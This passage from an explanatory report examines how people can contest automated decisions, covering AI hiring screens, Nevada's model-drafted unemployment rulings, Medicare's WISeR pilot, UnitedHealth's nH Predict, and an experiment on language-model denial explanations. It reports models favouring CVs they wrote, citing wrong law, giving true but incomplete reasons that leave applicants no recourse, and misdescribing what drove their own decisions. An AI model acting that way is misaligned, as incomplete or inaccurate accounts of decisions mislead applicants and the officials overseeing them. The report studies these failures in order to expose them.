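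Gaming is a more serious problem for detailed explanations, because applicants who know which words raise the score can add them to their CVs. However, Nora needs to know only that the model marked her as lacking a skill, and the advertisement already lists that skill. Employers can check for it at the interview and keep the exact weights secret. Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming anyway. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that applicants whose CVs were written by the same model that screened them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

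Employers can also point out that recruiters have always rejected people without giving reasons. But if a recruiter makes a mistake about the payroll program, Nora loses one job, while a model may repeat the mistake at every employer that uses the same tool. Workday has more than 11,500 customers, although it says each configures the software for itself.

The hardest objection is that a successful appeal may come too late. A platform can restore a post without harming anyone, but a company that has hired someone else can hardly dismiss that person because the model misread Nora's CV. Reviews would have to happen before the company fills the job, perhaps within a few days after the rejections go out. A later correction can still help where employers keep old applications. One of the disputed Workday features, Fetch, brings past applicants to recruiters' attention, so a record that wrongly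 shows no experience with the payroll program could also keep Nora from getting the next job.

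## Benefits and health coverage denied by software

An agency that refuses someone a public benefit has to apply a law that defines who qualifies, whereas a private employer may turn down an applicant for almost any reason. A person refused a benefit can argue that she meets the conditions, and in the United States she usually has a constitutional right to notice and a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it let officials stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. Courts still use the *Mathews* test, which weighs the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest in efficiency.

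Delay also does more harm here. Leyla's post loses readers while she waits, but someone without wages can lose their flat, and a patient can be left in pain. An agency or insurer can cause this harm just by not answering, and until it answers there is usually no decision to appeal.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) has adopted a Google language model to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, which are supposed to correct earlier mistakes.

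Suppose Ray, a hotel cook in Las Vegas, argues with his supervisor, says "I'm done for today" and goes home. The hotel records that he quit, and DETR denies him benefits because people who quit without good cause normally don't qualify. Ray appeals. A referee, a state employee who acts as the judge, hears him and the hotel by video. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), software transcribes the hearing, and the model compares the transcript with the law and similar cases and recommends a decision. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (2024) describes the method, retrieval, in which a program searches a database of Nevada's unemployment law and past appeals and gives the model the passages it finds. The referee signs the draft or revises it, and DETR looks into any disagreement.

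Accounts of the progress of Nevada's AI tool for unemployment appeals conflict. DETR reported in an award application, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), that it had cut response times by up to 75%. The state's chief information officer put the tool's accuracy at 99.99%, according to CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025). But in March 2026 DETR was still testing the model on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In some tests the model had cited the wrong Nevada law or not used all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both problems. The contract requires a success rate of only 90%, as judged by state workers, so the 99.99% may refer to a simpler task.

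In *Wrong answers, faster*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll describes the tool as already in use. None of these accounts includes the number of rulings the model has drafted since the launch or the number of drafts the referees changed. The second figure would be more useful. At exactly 90% accuracy, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong, and the referees would have to find them.

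People disagree about whether referees have time to do so. The model drafts a ruling in about five minutes, and the agency expects review to take another 10 to 30. Without the model, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the time savings "only happens if the review is very cursory". This is probably true of simple cases, which could take longer than before. In a complicated case, a careful referee could still save hours of writing. A referee who held the hearing also knows far more about the case than Weber, who signed Marta's refusal after reading ten lines. But the argument for speed has weakened, because the backlog fell from more than 40,000 appeals in 2023 to fewer than 5,000 by the time of Gizmodo's report.

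A mistake that gets past the referee is hard to undo. If the draft states that Ray "said he was done and left", the referee may find that he quit. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, points out that a district court cannot replace a referee's findings of fact with its own, so an invented or distorted fact may survive. Ray's best evidence is the recording of the hearing, which shows that the draft left out "for today". He would have more reason to check the recording if he knew that a model had written the draft. Claimants don't have to consent to the use of the model and can't opt out, and Driscoll considers it unclear whether the agency will tell them about it.

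Driscoll argues that the *Mathews* test favours claimants because they have a lot at stake and the model may invent citations. His claim that real error rates are much higher than 10% is weaker, because it relies on research into other language models. Tests of legal research tools from around 2024 reveal little about a current model. DETR could settle the question by publishing its own test results.

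### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly and has rarely required approval before treatment, known as prior authorization. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has hired one technology company for each state to review the requests.

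It is not publicly known whether the companies use language models. CMS invited them to use artificial intelligence and machine learning. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records and obtained about 1,000 pages, but reports that little is known about the AI systems.

A doctor sends the request to the company, which affirms it or does not. If it does not, the doctor can still treat the patient and bill Medicare, but the regional contractor that processes claims will refuse to pay. If the doctor skips the request, the company reviews the bill before payment, and the contractor follows the company's decision, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Floor* (2026). The contractor thus issues the formal denial, but the company makes the decision. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the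 pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. The arrangement resembles SCHUFA's, in which the bank refused the loan but the agency's score had determined the result.

A human clinician must review every denial, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026). Appeals go through Medicare's ordinary process, but they are available only after the doctor has performed the treatment and submitted a claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A patient whose request is denied must therefore find a doctor willing to risk not being paid, or agree to pay the bill herself if the appeal fails. A patient who can do neither goes without the treatment and has nothing to appeal.

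This restriction also weakens the main check on the companies. They earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, but they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Suppose a company wrongly denies 1,000 requests, and 50 patients get the treatment anyway, appeal and win. The company loses its payment for those 50 cases and keeps it for the other 950. CMS also cuts payments to companies with poor quality scores, but only by 5 to 10%, according to EFF.

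In the first three months, CMS sent formal letters to four of the six companies about failures that made decisions harder to challenge. The table summarises them, based on Hanson's account.

| Company and state | What CMS objected to |
|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days; the limit for an initial decision was three days |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to patients or providers |
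| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and questionable patterns of denials |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working a month after its planned opening |

Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start-up schedule and said the problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. But even if the clinical review was sound, a patient who gets a blank letter cannot tell whether a reviewer misread her file or her doctor forgot a form.

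The appeal figures are still missing. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS for approval, denial and appeal rates by state. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that lawmakers also wanted to know how many denials the companies had overturned after a discussion between doctors. For *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, Think Global Health asked the companies for data, and those in Oklahoma and Texas referred the question to CMS.

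The closest substitute comes from Texas, where the company approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physicians reviewed them, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. If both percentages refer to the same requests, review reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or 58%. Physician review clearly matters, but the first stage delays care for many patients whose treatment Medicare should cover. The 58% figure covers only the company's own reviews and may not apply elsewhere. Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. Early approvals in Ohio can't be used to judge medical need, because Innovaccer had told CMS that it would approve everything until its software was ready.

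Delay is the better-documented harm. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days, although CMS promises a response within 72 hours. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Doctors wrote to CMS about patients crying in pain while they waited. Patients and doctors interviewed for *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) described similar problems. Hospitals have an interest in fewer checks, and Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. CMS also has reason to check treatments that it considers prone to fraud and waste. Even so, a patient who rightly gets approval after eight weeks has suffered six weeks longer than she would have before, and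 an appeal cannot undo that.

Congress may end the pilot before anyone can evaluate it. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The current stopgap spending law, which leaves the pilot running, expires on 11 December 2026.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

About half of the people on Medicare get their coverage through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to provide the benefits. UnitedHealth is the largest of these insurers. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how many days of care she will need in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. It is an older predictive model, not a language model.

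In November 2023 the families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that the company used the model to cut off care against the advice of patients' doctors. They put the model's error rate at over 90% because, they said, patients who challenged denials won more than nine times in ten. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, successful appeals have exposed fewer than 2 mistakes in every 1,000 denials. The 90% figure covers only the denials that patients appealed, so, like TikTok's 46%, it is not an overall error rate.

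UnitedHealth says the model does not make decisions. A spokesperson told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that it is "a guide" for telling families and caregivers what help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. However, the news site STAT had reported that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the model projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Such a goal would make it hard for staff to depart from the projections. A close match between projected and actual stays would not prove that staff followed the model, since accurate projections would also match. Better evidence would be cases in which the patient's doctor asked for more time and coverage still ended on the projected day.

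Only UnitedHealth has those records. In March 2026 the judge ordered it to hand over internal documents on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The order came more than two years after the plaintiffs sued.

The judge dismissed several claims in February 2025 but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The plaintiffs argue in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that members paid premiums for a proper review of their claims and got nH Predict instead. If the court accepts this, they may not have to prove that each denial was medically wrong. The humanities scholars won with a similar challenge to how officials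 had made their decisions.

UnitedHealth argues that Medicare law overrides the claims, that the plaintiffs sued the wrong party and that they did not complete the mandatory appeals, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2025). Requiring appeals first is reasonable because they can correct mistakes faster than a lawsuit, but a patient has to pay for the nursing home herself while she appeals, or go home. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on a class action to September. In August the company was seeking to add a new defence. The court has not yet decided whether the model caused wrongful denials.

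### Few appeals, most of them successful

National figures suggest that the pattern alleged in the UnitedHealth case is common in a milder form. Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million requests for prior authorization in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%), according to the American Hospital Association's summary, *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy organisation KFF. These are the newest national figures, and they cover denials by staff as well as by any kind of software.

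People appealed about 470,000 denials and won about 380,000 of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least one in eleven of all denials. The other 3.6 million denials were not appealed, and the reversal rate doesn't show how many of them were wrong. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the reviewer made a mistake. If a doctor forgot to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal, the denial was justified by the original file even though the patient qualified for coverage.

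The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the success rate of appeals stayed about the same. If people had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen. The steady rate suggests that many of the people who still don't appeal would win if they did. This is not conclusive, because the mix of treatments and insurers also changed over those years.

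The American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* draws a similar conclusion from reports by the health department's inspector general. Only about a third of patients in those reports appealed, and the AMA infers that many patients never received necessary treatment they would probably have got on appeal. The AMA represents doctors, who dislike prior authorization, but KFF's figures are consistent with its conclusion.

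Traditional Medicare's own figures may give a better idea of what to expect from WISeR. In 2024 its reviewers denied 22.9% of a much smaller number of requests. In 2022, the last year with data, people appealed only 6.4% of denials. If that share applied to the more than 20,000 requests that two WISeR companies denied in three months, there would be about 1,300 appeals. The real number may be lower because the treatment must be performed before anyone can appeal.

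### Appeals written with language models

If most appeals succeed and few people file them, a tool that makes filing easier could help many patients. Several services now use language models to write appeal letters for patients. A typical one asks for the denial letter and medical history, finds the insurer's rule and supporting studies, and drafts an argument. Claimable, which sells such letters, has advertised a success rate of about 80%, similar to the rate for Medicare Advantage appeals in general. The two groups differ in their insurers and treatments, so this comparison doesn't show whether the letters improve a patient's chances. Measuring that would require comparing similar patients who appealed with and without a model's help. The main benefit may be that more people file appeals.

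A letter is most useful when the reviewer decides from documents alone. Ray's case depends on what he and his supervisor say at the hearing. A model could help him prepare but could not testify for him. A model writing a letter may also cite a study that doesn't exist or describe a symptom the patient never had, and an insurer that notices will trust the rest of the letter less. Patients should have their doctor check the letter's medical claims before sending it.

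Insurers and agencies can respond to a rising number of appeal letters by hiring more reviewers, letting software read the letters, or making it harder to file. Medicare Advantage rules limit the use of software. If an insurer denied care as medically unnecessary, a doctor who took no part in the denial must decide the appeal, and if the insurer upholds the denial, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. The DSA lets platforms restrict filing by suspending people who file too many unfounded complaints, but that would be much harder to justify for a benefit someone lives on. A better first denial letter would prevent some appeals.

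### Australia's guidance and its disability plans

Ray might never learn that a model drafted his ruling, but Australian guidance for federal agencies would require his notice to mention it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability* advises agencies to tell people when an AI system has materially influenced a decision with a legal or significant effect on them, and how they can challenge it. This applies even if the system only recommended a decision to an official, so it would cover both Nevada's tool and Weber's. Agencies should also preserve every right of review that would apply to a human decision, and have someone who can answer questions about the system in a court or tribunal. For a language model, that person would need the stored prompt, documents and output.

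The guidance sets out what agencies "should" do but does not itself give anyone an enforceable right. The government is working on legislation about automated decisions in response to an official inquiry into Robodebt, a scheme that used averaged income data to unlawfully demand repayments from welfare recipients.

An earlier version from the Digital Transformation Agency distinguishes judicial review, which examines whether a decision was lawful, from merits review, which examines whether it was the correct or preferable one. Merits review is usually more useful to someone who thinks the agency got the facts wrong.

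Planned changes to Australia's disability insurance scheme would restrict merits review of support plans calculated by software. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that a computer program would calculate participants' plans and budgets from a standardised assessment, and that staff would be unable to amend them. The Administrative Review Tribunal would lose the power to change a plan and could only send the case back for another assessment. The program applies a formula and is not known to involve a language model.

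A formula can treat people with similar needs more consistently than hundreds of planners with different habits would. But a participant may agree with every answer in her assessment and still object that the formula allows too little money for someone who needs two carers at night. A second assessment would produce the same answers and the same budget.

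## True explanations that do not help: an experiment on denied applications

A family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars admission under the federal rules, so software rejects the application. A language model then writes an explanation that is true and cites the right regulation, but mentions only the excess assets. The family brings its assets below the limit and applies again, and the software rejects it again because it owns a home.

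The example comes from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), an experiment on how often explanations fail in this way. An exact program made every decision, and language models only explained the results. An agency could easily divide the work like this, using a formula to decide on the benefit and a model to write the letter.

### When a true reason gives recourse

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if the applicant could turn the refusal into an approval by changing only the facts that the explanation cites, while still asking for the same thing. A student who wants one kind of federal aid gets no recourse from advice that works only if she applies for another kind.

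In symbols, x is the application, a list of facts, and D(x) is the decision, either allow or deny. Δ is the set of facts that the explanation cites as reasons, leaving out any that describe the request itself. The recourse validity RV is 1 if there is an application y for which

D(y) = allow, and y differs from x only in facts that belong to Δ.

If there is no such y, RV is 0.

Whether an explanation passes depends on the independent reasons for the refusal. An independent reason is a set of facts that forces a refusal whatever else is true of the applicant, and that would no longer do so if any of its facts were missing. If R₁ to Rₙ are all the independent reasons, then

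RV = 1 exactly when Δ contains at least one fact from every Rᵢ.

To see why, suppose the explanation cites no fact from one of the reasons. That reason still forces a refusal even if the applicant changes every cited fact. If the explanation cites a fact from every reason, the uncited facts contain no complete reason and cannot force a refusal, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval.

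Two independent reasons count against the family, R₁ = {assets} and R₂ = {home}. The model's explanation included only the assets, so Δ contains nothing from R₂ and RV is 0. An explanation that included both facts would have an RV of 1.

An explanation doesn't have to cite every fact that makes up a reason for refusal. Under food assistance rules, for example, an applicant can be refused because she studies at least half-time and meets none of the student exemptions. Citing either fact is enough, because that reason no longer applies if she leaves the course or qualifies for an exemption.

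Because the problem follows from the rules, an agency can predict it before a model writes any explanations. In six of the experiment's seven rule systems, 95% to 100% of refusals with several independent reasons had no single true reason that would give the person recourse. The exception was a set of permissions for a code-sharing site, where every reason included the person's lack of a certain role, so giving her that role removed all the reasons at once.

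### Seven rule systems and 420 cases

Arunkumar turned seven sets of existing rules into small programs. Three cover food assistance (SNAP), public housing and federal student aid in the US. The other four control access to computer systems, such as who may edit a shared document. Each program describes a request by 5 to 10 facts, few enough to check every combination. Arunkumar drew 60 refusals from each rule system, half with several reasons and half with one, for a total of 420 cases.

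Twenty language models received the request, the decision and the rules, and each wrote an explanation of two to four sentences for the operator's records. Eleven were small open models, which anyone can download, with 8 to 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Four were larger open models with 27 to 32 billion, and five were frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model answered each prompt five times, and the instructions were varied, for a total of 141,750 explanations. In a separate run, a language model listed the facts that each explanation cited. The program then calculated whether changing those facts could lead to approval.

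The lists of cited facts could contain mistakes. In the only human check, the author labelled 200 explanations and agreed with the software's verdict on recourse for 95% of them. Labels from several independent people would have been better evidence, but errors of this size could not explain the large differences between models.

The simplified rules are a more serious limit. The program for food assistance covers only people who live alone, and the regulations it is based on do not yet reflect recent changes in the law. The cases are also synthetic, and every combination of facts was equally likely to come up. Under the housing rules, 96% of the combinations that lead to refusal have several independent reasons, compared with 70% under the food assistance rules. Real applicants may fail far more often on a single ground, such as income. Agencies could count single-ground refusals in their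 own files to learn how many people a one-reason letter misleads.

### Why checking for truth misses the problem

The models usually named a real reason for denial, but this was a poor guide to whether the explanation would help. In the housing cases with several reasons for denial, the eleven small models named a real one 99% of the time but gave recourse only 20% of the time.

The experiment measured how well different checks can tell useful explanations from useless ones. A check succeeds on a pair of explanations if it scores the one that gives recourse above the one that does not. Guessing would succeed in 50% of pairs. In cases with several reasons, checking whether the explanation named a real reason succeeded in 49%. For the small models, the same check succeeded in 93% of pairs when there was only one reason, because recourse then requires only naming that reason. Of the explanations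 that stated at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the applicant refused.

Three language models acting as judges rated the correctness of the explanations from 1 to 5. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5, but these ratings ranked the useful explanation higher in only 56% to 62% of pairs. Arunkumar also asked the judges whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named. GPT-6 Luna was right in 97% of pairs and Gemma-4-31B in 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B in only 67%. An agency without an exact program to test its judge against would have trouble finding out how reliable that judge is.

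*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness using a stricter standard. The researchers asked six models to apply written rules to cases and checked whether the reasoning covered every condition the rules required, even where one condition would have settled the case. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions came with incomplete or inconsistent reasoning. The best of eighteen existing tools for evaluating answers could distinguish complete from incomplete reasoning in only 57% of pairs. Arunkumar's measure is closer to what applicants need, because an applicant who knows what to change doesn't need a full derivation.

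### Which models gave recourse

In the cases with several reasons, the frontier models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of their explanations. The larger open models ranged from 44% to 97%, with Gemma-4-31B the highest, and the small ones from 23% to 70%. An agency can therefore run a model on its own computers without accepting poor explanations, but it has to give the model the rules. Without them, Gemma-4-31B fell to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% in the housing cases.

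The table shows the share of explanations that gave recourse, which fell in every group as the number of reasons increased. The reasoning column covers four open models that worked through the problem in writing before answering.

| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models told to name every rule | Four open models with reasoning | Frontier models | Facts the applicant must change, on average |
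|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

The last row covers only 34 cases. The frontier models also ran with little reasoning. When three of them ran with more reasoning on these cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only two points. Better models will probably shrink the problem further. But people with four or more reasons against them lose the most from a partial answer, since they could go through several rounds of changes and refusals.

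### What improved the explanations

Arunkumar tried several remedies on the cases with several reasons.

| Remedy | Models tested | Explanations that gave recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the person would need to change | 3 small open models | Between 6 points fewer and 2 points more |
| Address the applicant, at any length | 11 small open models | 14 points more on average |
| Ask for every rule that causes the refusal | 14 open models that began below 90% | 14 to 61 points more |
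| Switch on reasoning | 4 open models | 89% to 99%, up from 40% to 77% |
| Switch on reasoning and ask for every rule | 2 open models | 97% to 98% |
| Have the program supply every reason | 3 small open models | 95% on average, up from about 31% |

The first remedy can fail because a model that has found only one reason will base its advice on that reason. Most of the gain from addressing the applicant came from the extra length. Asking for every rule takes one sentence in the prompt and closed 35% to 79% of the gap to 100%, though less than half of it for four of the 14 models. The frontier models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve.

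Longer lists have a drawback that recourse validity does not measure. An explanation that cites every fact in the file scores 1 whenever recourse is possible, although it tells the applicant almost nothing. When the small models had to name every rule, they cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and for ten of the eleven, a larger share of those facts were irrelevant to the refusal. A family could sell a car because of a reason that never applied. Letting the program supply the reasons avoids most of this, because its list is complete and contains nothing invented. An agency that already decides by exact rules has such a program, so the model only has to put the list into plain words.

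### Does the advice work as written?

Under recourse validity, an explanation counts as useful if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the denial, even if the explanation doesn't name that change. Arunkumar therefore also tested the advice itself. A model extracted the concrete changes each explanation proposed, and the program decided the case again with exactly those changes.

Three small models had to say what the person should change, and their advice worked in 17% to 21% of explanations, compared with a recourse validity of 25% to 34%. Thirteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, wrote explanations addressed to the applicant. Their advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, compared with a recourse validity of 37% to 95%. Part of the difference arises because an explanation may name a problem without giving the solution, which the reader can often work out. Nobody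 checked the extracted changes by hand, so these figures are less certain than the main results.

Arunkumar also had six language models read refusals with at least two separate reasons and choose which facts to change. Their choices dealt with every reason in 1% to 4% of trials when the explanation named one reason, and in 11% to 96%, depending on the model, when it named all of them. These results don't show how people would read the letters, but a person whose letter mentions only her assets has no more reason than a model to suspect that her home is also a problem.

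### Advice from a model about its own decisions

Marta's credit fund has no exact program, because a language model read her file and recommended the refusal. If the fund asks the same model what would have changed its answer, the model has to predict its own behaviour. A fund might be tempted to ask, because this would quickly produce the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

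In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models could predict what would change their own decisions. In one task, a model judged from four facts whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million. It then had to alter the facts so that its answer would change, and the researchers used a fresh run to check whether it did. Without further instructions, OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price, it simply described the largest house possible. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. In a task about people's incomes, this instruction lowered the average success rate from 97% to 36%.

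The model could truthfully tell Marta that it would have approved the loan if she earned €500,000 a year, which is useless advice. It could also wrongly tell her that a raise of €100 a month would be enough.

Newer or larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on two language tasks and found that each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When a prompt made the model name the key evidence before editing it, the edits were smaller and closer to the passages that people considered important, but they changed the model's answer less often. A fund that chose its prompt by how sensible the advice sounded would therefore have picked the worse one.

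A model's list of the factors that mattered most is not reliable either. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having them match invented clients with financial advisers and name the three client facts that had influenced them most. The researchers then changed one fact at a time to see how often the recommendation changed. In 57.6% of responses, a fact that the model had left out mattered more than at least one of the three it had named. This test can itself miss facts that matter when a refusal has several independent reasons. Changing only the family's assets, or only its home, leaves the refusal in place, so neither fact would seem to matter. The paper's second test, which keeps one fact and removes the others, would detect both.

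The safest approach is to test the advice before sending it. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes changes to a refused application and the decision system judges each one. The applicant receives only changes that the system approved and that do not alter facts she cannot change. With at most 30 calls to the language model, the method found more distinct options than three older methods, although one older method's options required fewer changes. Marta's fund could do the same with its own model, provided it ran each version of the application many times.

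Even tested advice may be hard to follow. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that such explanations tell people where they need to get to but not how to get there. In real life, changing one fact often changes others. If Marta takes a second job to raise her income, she may have to pay for childcare, and her file would then differ from the one tested with the fund's model.

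### Satisfying a reason and refuting it

All this advice serves recourse, in which the family meets the requirement behind a reason for denial, for example by reducing its assets. To contest the decision, the family has to refute the reason, for example by proving that the agency counted a relative's savings account as the family's own. It also has to address every independent reason for the denial. Freiesleben and colleagues test for wrong data by asking whether the correct data would reverse the result. Correcting the family's assets alone would not reverse the denial if the record of the home is accurate.

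The table shows what a complete list would give the family, depending on which of the agency's two records are right.

| The agency's records | If the letter mentions only the assets | If the letter mentions both reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | The family reduces its assets and gets another refusal | It knows that it must change both before it applies again |
| Both are wrong | It disproves the asset figure, but the refusal stands because of the home | It disproves both in one appeal and should win |
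| Only the asset figure is wrong | It disproves the figure, but the refusal stands | It knows that an appeal alone will fail while it owns the home |
| Only the record of the home is wrong | It reduces its assets and gets another refusal | It reduces its assets and has the other record corrected |

With the short letter, the family fails in all four situations, including the one where both records are wrong and it should have won on the first appeal. The agency could answer each successful objection with the next reason on its list without ever lying. If the first letter listed every reason, the family could prepare its whole case at once.

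Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model rejects a claim because the claimant missed a deadline, although she has a valid waiver. The rejection is still correct, because the claim was never covered. She can refute the stated reason by producing the waiver, but she would still lose. If the model had cited the lack of coverage, she could have checked whether that was true.

A reason may also rest on something that the applicant cannot change, such as her citizenship or a past conviction. Among the benefit refusals with several reasons, the share in which no change by the applicant could help ranged from 45% for food assistance to 86% for public housing. Freiesleben and colleagues note that public records sometimes belong to a different person with the same name. An applicant whom the software refused because of a stranger's conviction needs to see that reason, which an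 adviser who thinks only of recourse might leave out of the letter.

The two aims also require different details about each reason. For recourse, the family needs to know the limit it has to meet, $100,000. To contest the agency's figure, it needs to know what amount the agency recorded and where that amount came from. Huang and Grote describe a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. An explanation of what would have changed the result reveals the mistake only if it happens to mention that ratio. They argue that the bank should simply show her the data it holds and ask her whether it is correct. They also suggest having case workers who know the system help people find errors, which would cost more but would help applicants who don't know what to look for.

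Credit law in the United States already partly addresses this problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that a lender that refuses someone must state all the principal reasons. Since 2022, the responsible federal agency has made clear that this duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. However, the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice that lists "income" may include neither the threshold nor the recorded amount. The official guidance also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, according to Arunkumar. That may be good advice for a credit score, where many factors each contribute a little. But under rules like those for public housing, where any one reason is enough for a refusal, a notice that stops at four can leave out the reason that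 will cause the next refusal.

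## Quotes supplied by the model as evidence

Even if an agency's letter lists every reason for its decision, a family has to trust that its file contains what the letter describes. A quote from the file lets the family check the reason against the original text. If the quote matches, the family knows that the words are there, but not whether they justify the decision or influenced it.

### Four checks on one removal

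Suppose the model that removed Leyla's post had to support its decision with one quote from the post and one from the rule:

```
{
  "violation": 1,
  "rule_ids": ["H2"],
  "post_quote": "immigrants are rats",
  "rule_quote": "Do not compare people to animals because of their origin.",
  "rationale": "The post compares immigrants to rats."
}
```

Leyla can check that the quoted words exist by searching for them, and a program can do the same in a fraction of a second. She finds the insult in her post and the prohibition in H2. If the platform had shortened H2 for the prompt, her search of the public rules could have failed even if the model had copied the prompt exactly. Only the operator can search the text that the model received.

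Leyla sees at once that the quote is unfair in context. It leaves out "A man on the tram told my brother that", so her report of an insult reads as if she were making the insult herself. A program could help a hurried moderator by printing the sentence around each quote, but it can't judge whether the missing words matter.

The model's quote shows that the passage makes the comparison H2 forbids, but not that the exception for condemning such language doesn't apply. Leyla needs the whole rule to argue that the exception applies. A reviewer then has to decide whether it does, because she condemns the man indirectly, by adding that nobody spoke up.

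Only someone who can run the model on the original prompt can test whether the decision would change without the quoted passage. Suppose the platform submits the full post 100 times and the model removes it 97 times. Without the quoted words, the model removes the rest of the post only twice, so the decision clearly depended on the quote. The platform then puts the insult back, deletes "A man on the tram told my brother that", and gets 99 removals. This second result is much more useful to Leyla, because it shows that the words that should have brought her post under the exception made a difference of only two runs in a hundred.

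| Check | Can Leyla make it? | Can a simple program make it? | Result in her case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words exist in the source | Yes, with the post and the rule in front of her | Yes | Passes |
| The quote is fair in context | Yes | No | Fails |
| The passage meets the whole rule | She can argue it, but a reviewer must decide | No | Fails |
| The decision changes without the passage | No | Only if the operator connects it to the model | Passes |

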